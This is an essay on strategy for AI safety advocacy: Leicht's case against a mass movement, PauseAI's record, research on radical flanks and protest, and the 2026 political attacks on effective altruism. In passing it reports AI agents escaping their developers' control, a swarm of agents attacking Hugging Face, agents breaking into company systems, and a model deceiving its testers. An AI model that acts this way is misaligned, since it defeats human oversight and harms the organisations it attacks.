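EA can do a lot of good with a few thousand committed people and some rich donors. AI safety needs governments to restrain an industry that can outspend it, so mass support looks more useful to AI safety than to EA. But in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would do more harm than good and that funders should keep well away from attempts to organise the public.

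One argument against seeking numbers is that a mass movement may struggle to change its demands. Nobody yet knows which laws would make advanced AI safe, and the best guess changes with the technology. A campaign that had demanded a halt at the level of GPT-4, or strict rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would already be out of date. Experts can drop a proposal quickly, but people who have marched for it may see a change as betrayal. Leicht points to the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and couldn't then get them to support another. Demands that are realistic today, such as protection for whistleblowers, are too dull to draw a crowd.

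Supporters would also find it hard to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and explain why. No such count exists for the risk of human extinction. Some apparent victories might even make things worse. For example, if companies stopped releasing their most powerful models but kept using them internally, the public would see less of the danger.

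Leicht expects others to take over the movement because its original cause offers people so little that is concrete. Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of large companies. These worries are easier to campaign on, and politicians could respond to them with laws that do nothing about loss of control, while still truthfully saying that they had regulated AI.

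Leicht's last premise is that a funded movement would risk being seen as astroturf, and so losing credibility, even if every member were sincere. In 2025 the Senate threw out a proposed ban on state AI laws with 99 votes, and Leicht thinks it did so because the opposition was plainly genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 angry letters mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters feel. If they learn that a foundation paid someone to organise the letters, they will take the letters less seriously, and they may then dismiss letters that nobody organised as well.

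Leicht would prefer small organisations that each speak for a specific group about a specific problem, such as artists on copyright. The model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. If one of these groups embarrassed itself, the damage would be less likely to spread to AI safety researchers.

### Why others want ordinary supporters

PauseAI's answer starts with what politicians have to gain. It says a member of the European Parliament told its organisers that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. She may have been politely refusing, but her explanation fits the polls, which show wide agreement but very little voting on the issue. Experts can tell politicians what to do, but they can't make inaction politically risky on their own.

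Social Change Lab doubts that gains won in private will last. Transformer lists what insiders had achieved by late 2025, including President Biden's executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, and notes that President Trump cancelled the order. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab names five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, an event that spurs people to act, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political system open to change. In mid-2025, clearly none of the five was fully in place for AI, and many people were enjoying their chatbots.

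Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the movement needs people from outside the field. In it, Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI whether or not the movement gets involved in politics, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. The essay contrasts this with a protest in San Francisco that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. They were nearly all white and mostly men, and few passers-by would have understood their signs about computer chips. McCoy thinks the people AI is already hurting would fight harder.

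Tests of campaign messages support part of this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a larger randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition.

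The two studies had different results on jobs, perhaps because only one was limited to Britain or because they measured different things, but extinction came last in both. Campaigners may still have reason to mention it, because a message that moves few people may move the ones who will work on the problem for years, and a petition about water use isn't a demand for safer AI. The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 participants, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. Leicht fears the reverse, that present harms will push out concern about catastrophe, which those experiments didn't test.

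### How well have Leicht's predictions held up?

Fifteen months is a short time to test Leicht's warning, and the movement it was about has stayed small. PauseAI says it has spent $600,000 since 2023, about 4% of what the super PAC network Public First spent on one New York primary. It is organised in more than 15 countries and has thousands of supporters and volunteers. Its biggest protest up to early 2026, held in London that February, drew about 300 people.

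Changing policy demands have caused less trouble than Leicht expected. PauseAI has organised around the same simple idea since 2023 and leaves the drafting of laws to other groups. A law can also let a regulator set technical thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify the most capable models, but lets the European Commission change it. So a movement can ask for a regulator with real powers and stay out of the technical details. PauseAI hasn't yet faced the harder test of having to tell its members that a pause is the wrong demand.

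Leicht still looks right about visible progress. Campaigners can point to the AI agents that escaped their developers' control in summer 2026 as failures, but they can't use those escapes to measure success. If companies report fewer escapes next year, their systems may be safer, or the companies may be disclosing less. Anthropic's delay of its next model looked like a victory for people who want a pause, though forecasters expected the delay to make almost no difference.

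The prediction that other causes would take over is partly right. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. A supporter who attended the London march was disappointed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction. PauseAI had written that people who came because of present harms ended the day agreeing on a pause, but the same supporter saw nobody change their mind. The organisers had chosen the demand for a pause before the march began.

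But people went straight to opposing data centres, rather than joining an AI safety movement and then being diverted from it. By spring 2026 more than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting data centres, and a petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. AI safety groups did not create this opposition and could not have prevented it by staying out of public campaigning.

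Influence can also run the other way, with concern about existential risk finding a place in a bill that is mainly popular for other reasons. Bernie Sanders's bill for a moratorium on data centres would ban exports of advanced AI chips to any country without laws to protect workers, the environment, and humanity from "existential risks". This contradicts a prediction, discussed in *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, that such a moratorium would ignore existential risk and so lack controls on exporting chips. The bill has not become law, and legislators looking for a compromise might drop the export ban first.

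Opponents did make accusations of astroturfing. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money", and others accuse EA of coordinating the campaigns. Leicht's stronger claim was that politicians would then doubt public support even when nobody had paid for it. That hasn't happened with data centres, which candidates treated as a serious issue in the midterms. It could still happen with AI safety, where more of the visible activity is paid.

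### What confrontational members do to moderates

Leicht also worries that extreme protesters would discredit everyone else. Researchers use the term *radical flank effect* for the way a movement's most confrontational members help or harm its moderates. Radicals can help by drawing attention to the issue or by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison, but they can do harm if the public sees no difference between the two groups.

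In experiments, radical groups tend to increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. The sociologists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online studies with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the movement that was either moderate or radical. They supported the first group more when the other one used radical tactics, which included destroying property and violence. Radical demands didn't have this effect. But the descriptions made it clear that the groups were separate, and people who glance at a headline may not notice that.

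A real protest gave a similar but smaller result. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed structures above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to shift more. The protest may not have caused the whole increase, because the study had no control group unexposed to news of it and a United Nations climate conference was under way at the time.

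*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a later British trial that avoided that problem by randomly assigning who read the news. The researchers showed each of 100 newspaper articles about disruptive protests to 26 people. The 2,573 readers were more likely to bring up the environment as an important issue than the 649 people who read nothing. However, the researchers asked right after people had read the article, and such effects often fade.

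Radical tactics can hurt the group that uses them while helping more moderate ones, as Insulate Britain shows. It blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public hated it, and the group declared that it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a far more prominent issue, which helped moderate organisations win changes in policy. Something like this may be happening to PauseAI. One sympathetic commenter noticed that a Future of Life Institute statement against superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. The institute is also richer and better known, so the radical flank effect isn't the only possible explanation.

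Violence is different because, outside experiments, it can change what the argument is about. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. When protesters started violence, journalists and politicians talked less about civil rights and more about crime and disorder. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, which probably decided the election. The 1968 estimate relies on rainfall, so the objections to weather studies of the Tea Party apply here too. It also doesn't contradict the experiments, because someone can think better of a moderate group after a riot and still vote for the candidate who promises order.

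AI safety had its own case on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI and human extinction, and who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned it "unequivocally". On social media, many people with no connection to AI safety cheered the attack.

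The two Annenberg surveys were taken before and after that date, and the share of Americans who wanted more regulation barely changed between them. So the attack doesn't seem to have turned the public against regulation, perhaps because most people never connected the two. No one has measured how it affected the trust of officials and company staff, which matters more to researchers who rely on private access. All the experiments on radical flanks have studied members of the public.

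Moderates can protect themselves only if people can tell them apart from the radicals, and AI safety groups make this hard. PauseAI and PauseAI US share a name but are separate organisations with different leaders. One critic refuses to fund either because of personal attacks by the head of PauseAI US. Many AI safety groups also depend on the same few donors. Separate names and funding would help the moderates more than another statement condemning violence.

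### Which of these disagreements can evidence settle?

The most important factual question is whether people who join because of jobs or data centres later come to care about losing control of AI. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, calls such issues "side roads" to the same destination. Leicht expects people to remain focused on the issues that brought them in. Researchers could find out by following a few hundred new recruits for a year, but nobody appears to have done so. They could also show legislators' staff the same letters with and without a note that a foundation had paid for the campaign, to see whether the note changes how staff respond.

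No experiment would settle the disagreement about goals. Leicht wants certain kinds of law, and judges public involvement by whether it helps to pass them. Akshyae Singh, who runs a training scheme for people who make videos about AI safety, objects that a small group from rich countries can't design a solution for everyone else without hearing from them. Someone who agrees with Singh would want a broad movement even if insiders were better at getting bills passed. The argument within EA also comes from different goals, since people who mainly want more donations have less reason to be selective than people who want better research.

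How soon people expect dangerous AI systems matters as much. If those systems are three years away, losing goodwill in the 2040s matters little, and Cotton-Barratt's reasoning favours seeking publicity now. But three years is hardly enough to build a large membership, so a short timeline also favours relying on people who already know the officials. If there are twenty years left, a movement has time to grow, but also to suffer for its early mistakes. Campaigners who agree about the research on protest can therefore disagree about whether to hold one because they expect different timelines.

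## Can AI safety spread apart from effective altruism?

Concern about AI has already spread far beyond effective altruism. AI safety organisations have separated from EA much less, because many still share its donors and hire from its circles. In 2026 the Trump administration used these ties to argue that worry about AI was an EA project. Other critics complained that EA was too close to the AI companies to restrain them.

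### What still connects them

Money is the strongest link between AI safety and effective altruism. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn largely finances, have paid for much of the AI safety field. Coefficient Giving has also had ties to AI companies for years. Scribner notes that it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It disclosed at the time that Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

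The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, Dustin Moskovitz took part, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies later invested about $500 million. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, and her husband, Karnofsky, works there.

Anthropic's leaders nevertheless say that they are not effective altruists. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects several of these statements. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member, but he signed Giving What We Can's pledge in its early years, so he was once closer to the movement than that answer suggests.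 People can still have friends and ideas from a movement after they stop using its name.

AI safety's link to EA is weakening fastest in careers. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who attended an EA conference in 2017, now thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement. She writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the field has built its own training programmes, and that many people join because they care about AI, not because of EA. Some of them would rather not be called "AI safety" either. The separation is recent, since BlueDot, one of the main programmes, grew out of an EA group in Cambridge.

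EA could survive a complete break more easily than many AI safety groups. Zachary Robinson of CEA told AFP that for many years global health has received much more EA money than AI has. If the AI safety groups left, they would have to find other donors, while GiveWell would go on funding malaria nets.

### Worried people who have never heard of EA

Almost everyone who fears AI does so without knowing what EA is. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned about AI threatening human survival. In early 2025, at most 2% of adults could explain EA. Even if all of that 2% were very concerned, they would be only about one in nineteen of the adults who are. Publicity since then has probably raised awareness of EA, but awareness would have to be many times higher before a large share of the people worried about AI knew what EA is.

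Many of these people also worry about different things. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. In the poll they reported, about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Opponents of data centres worry mostly about electricity and water.

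EA could still have influenced them indirectly, because it funded much of the early research on AI safety. A voter who reads about an AI model that deceived its testers may be reading about the work of researchers funded by Coefficient Giving. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an EA conference in October, told AFP that without EA's pioneers nobody would take AI safety seriously today. That is too strong, since AI agents that break into other companies' computers would have alarmed people anyway.

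### Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic

The administration's first big attack on EA came during a dispute about weapons and surveillance. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted a statement on X, which the EA Forum discussion *Department of War* reproduces in full. He demanded access to Anthropic's models for "every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He also ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he said would bar military contractors from doing business with it.

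Months of negotiation had broken down because Anthropic wanted to exclude two military uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, argued that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic also promised to fight the designation in court. The statement didn't mention EA, and an engineer or civil liberties lawyer with no interest in EA could have made the same arguments.

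Effective altruists disagreed about how to react. One person on the forum had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that EA had a public relations problem with half the American political spectrum, and that it didn't have to fight Trump's supporters over AI safety. A third pointed out that Anthropic had objected to autonomous weapons only because the technology wasn't reliable yet.

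### September's argument about slowing down

The September attacks were about something else. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call.

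President Trump replied on Monday with six social media posts. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and compared fear of AI to warnings about climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he blamed Democrats for stoking the panic. But he also said that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which would hardly have been necessary if the danger were a hoax (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes both claims).

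Trump's posts, as news organisations quoted them, didn't name EA, but his officials did. The slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" appeared on the account of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said EA-linked groups belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that the administration's memes were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

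The following week, a memo circulated in the White House claiming that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and ranks "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". AFP later called it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo report that its author was a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there. Nolan and Forlini likewise quote Hegseth's phrase "sanctimonious rhetoric" beside the September slogans, though he wrote it in February.

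The February dispute was about who decides how the military uses an AI model, and the September dispute was about whether to slow the development of AI. Somebody could easily support the Pentagon on the first and Amodei on the second, but blaming EA for both made them look like a single fight between patriots and an ideology.

EA also has critics on the left. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026, *The New Republic*) argues that rich people in Silicon Valley embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026, *The Nation*) calls EA's excesses far worse than the gloom about AI that Trump complains of. AI safety could therefore lose some left-wing allies too if people come to see it as part of EA.

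### Is there a funded network?

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the administration's charge. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to exploit the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a revised bill on advanced AI. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

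Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and Wang traces both to EA. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and worked from 2024 to 2025 for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's.

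These ties are evidence of a network, but several of them are weak evidence of coordination. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, two years before Hedley joined Longview. American companies can't donate directly to candidates for Congress, and such contributor rankings add up gifts from a company's employees and its political action committee. Wang also counts the Roots of Progress Institute, a former employer of Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, as an EA link. The institute promotes technological progress, so it would be unlikely to join a plot to slow that progress down.

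Campaigners and congressional staff often keep proposals ready for a crisis, which would explain the speed of the bills equally well without anyone having staged the crisis. To prove premeditation, Wang would need something like a message or contract in which a funder told these groups what to do. Still, the shared funding could make some of these groups reluctant to criticise one another, and people who hear five of them agree may think they have heard five independent opinions.

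Rao thinks the people in what he calls the "EA formation" are good at attaching probabilities to claims but bad at doubting the framework that produced them, such as their assumptions about which futures matter. If many of them learned to think in the same way, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion without coordinating. Solving that would take more people in the field with other training and other values, rather than more disclosure of funding.

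EA's organisations have mostly replied by explaining themselves. Robinson told AFP, in the report eNCA carried, that some of EA's ideas are strange enough for people to misunderstand in good faith, and that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety". Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it good that the movement has no leader, though its story sometimes goes untold as a result. Olvera lists work that the headlines leave out, such as helping to save about 340,000 lives, by GiveWell's estimate.

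Olvera also wants to separate AI safety from its gloomiest members. She describes those who put the chance of human extinction above 50% as a loud minority, and suspects that some of them exaggerate their certainty to get people to act. William MacAskill was disappointed by Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Distancing AI safety from its gloomiest members may reassure officials, but it won't help much against critics who object to the funding.

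### Too close to the companies?

Other people who fear advanced AI think EA doesn't oppose the industry enough. Williams (2026) makes this case in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, an essay in the magazine *AI Frontiers*. He adds that EA is too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and he wants humanists to lead instead. In *Suicidal Compassion*, in the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so some of the harshest attacks on ideas associated with EA now come from the AI safety field's own leaders.

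The worry about values applies to only some effective altruists, and few people who donate to buy malaria nets have any view on happy AIs. The conflict of interest is clearer. Anthropic is preparing for what could be a record stock market flotation, and some of its staff will want to donate part of their new wealth. If a safety group expected $10 million in Anthropic shares, a law that halved the share price would cost it $5 million. The group would then have a reason to prefer gentler laws, even if nobody asked it to.

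Some people in this position have acted against their financial interests. The employees who signed July's letter asked for a slowdown that could reduce the value of their own shares. The evaluators at METR, whom Anthropic lets inside the company, have publicly criticised its risk report. But both examples fit a milder form of Williams's complaint, that people close to the companies will ask for a slower race and better reports without demanding that the companies give up.

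Wang and Williams seem to contradict each other, since one accuses EA of trying to hold back the industry and the other accuses it of protecting the industry. Both could be partly right if many effective altruists want AI companies to continue under stricter rules. That position would anger both people who want no rules and people who want to stop the companies altogether.

### Did the attacks change what people think?

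Nolan and Forlini wrote in *Fortune* that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have grown" since the September campaign began. Their evidence was Politico's poll on whether AI might destroy humanity. Politico's pollsters interviewed people from 13 to 15 September, starting the day before Trump's posts and finishing just as the attacks on EA were spreading. One poll also can't show growth without an earlier one to compare it with.

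Later polls show mixed results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey from 18 to 21 September. But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that views of AI had become more favourable. In early October 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The gap between those figures moved by ten points, and if Navigator surveyed about 1,000 people each time, chance alone could move it by around eight. People can also like the chatbots they use now and still fear future AI, so the two polls don't necessarily conflict.

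Even a clear rise in concern wouldn't show that the attacks had backfired. Trump was responding to Amodei's essay and to weeks of news about runaway agents, which could worry people on their own. Concern might have risen further if he had said nothing. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the Pentagon's slogan to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone the same questions about AI.

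Trump didn't win the argument outright. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which most voters said his administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

### When do people follow their party?

Experiments suggest that party leaders can change their supporters' views, at least on policies those supporters haven't thought much about. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a generous or a harsh welfare policy. Liberals supported the harsh one if he told them Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if he told them Republicans did. Both groups believed they had judged the policy on its merits. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) tested ten issues on which Trump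 had taken both sides. Republicans tended to move left when they heard his liberal position and right when they heard his conservative one.

By this reasoning, Trump's posts should reduce concern among Republicans, but evidence still persuades people whose leader disagrees with it. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) gave about 4,500 Americans persuasive messages on 24 issues, sometimes along with the opposing view of Trump or Joe Biden. The leaders' views often had more effect than the messages, but the messages persuaded people about as much whether or not they were shown their leader's opposing view. News of another AI escape could therefore worry Republicans even while Trump calls it a hoax.

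Leaders can also turn their opponents against a policy by backing it. Stephen Nicholson (2012) found that this effect was stronger than the effect of a leader's support on their own party. Something similar could be happening with AI. YouGov found that worry about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives. Liberals may have become more worried for other reasons during those three years, though, including the friendship between technology executives and Trump.

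Attacks on EA work differently because they try to discredit the source of a message. In a 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles and attributed them to trusted or distrusted sources. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because people remembered the argument and no longer connected it with the source. To discredit warnings about AI in this way, officials have to teach the public what EA is, persuade people to dislike it, and convince them that the warnings come from it, which is hard to do with a slogan.

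An unexpected messenger can be especially convincing. Berinsky (2017) found that a Republican was particularly effective at rebutting a false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels", because Republicans stood to gain politically if people believed the rumour. AI safety campaigners might therefore gain more from one conservative Republican who supports their bill than from ten more researchers.

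### A broad issue or a party label

AI safety could become an issue like food safety, with many sponsors who dislike one another but agree that someone should inspect the product. Or it could become partisan, as climate change did, with people taking sides out of party loyalty without looking at the details. As of late 2026, there are signs of both.

| What to watch | If it becomes a broad issue | If it becomes a party label | Late 2026 |
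|---|---|---|---|
| Concern by party | The gap holds steady or shrinks | The gap widens with each new incident | 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious |
| Trust to handle AI | No lasting lead for either party | One party leads by a wide margin | Small leads that differ from poll to poll |
| Sponsors of bills | Both parties, including on the final vote | Nearly all from one party | Bills from both, none of them law |
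| Who pays campaigners | Unions, churches, parents' groups and many small donors | A few EA donors and Anthropic | Mostly a few large donors |
| Opponents' arguments | Costs, jobs and whether a rule would work | Who the campaigners are | Both |

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. In a September poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, voters trusted Republicans slightly more on the issue (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In Navigator's October survey, Democrats had a small lead and many people trusted neither party. The two polls asked different people in different ways, so they don't show a swing to the Democrats.

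Republican voters also don't seem to have settled on a view. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll that doesn't name its pollster, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on the two days after Trump's posts. It found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, though hardly anyone would say they were against safety. It also found that 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Trump has the best chance of persuading those undecided Republicans, who mostly approve of him in general.

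China may divide the parties more than EA does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in Politico's poll were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. If the split comes from fear of China, AI safety groups can't close it by cutting their ties to EA.

Campaigners have more control over who funds AI safety work than over the other signs in the table. A union or a church that funded its own AI safety staff would be hard to dismiss as a front for Moskovitz, and it could criticise Anthropic without worrying about donated shares. The most revealing test would be a vote in Congress on an AI safety bill that Trump openly opposed. Republicans who supported it would risk a primary challenge, so their votes would be stronger evidence of support than poll answers,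 which carry no such risk.
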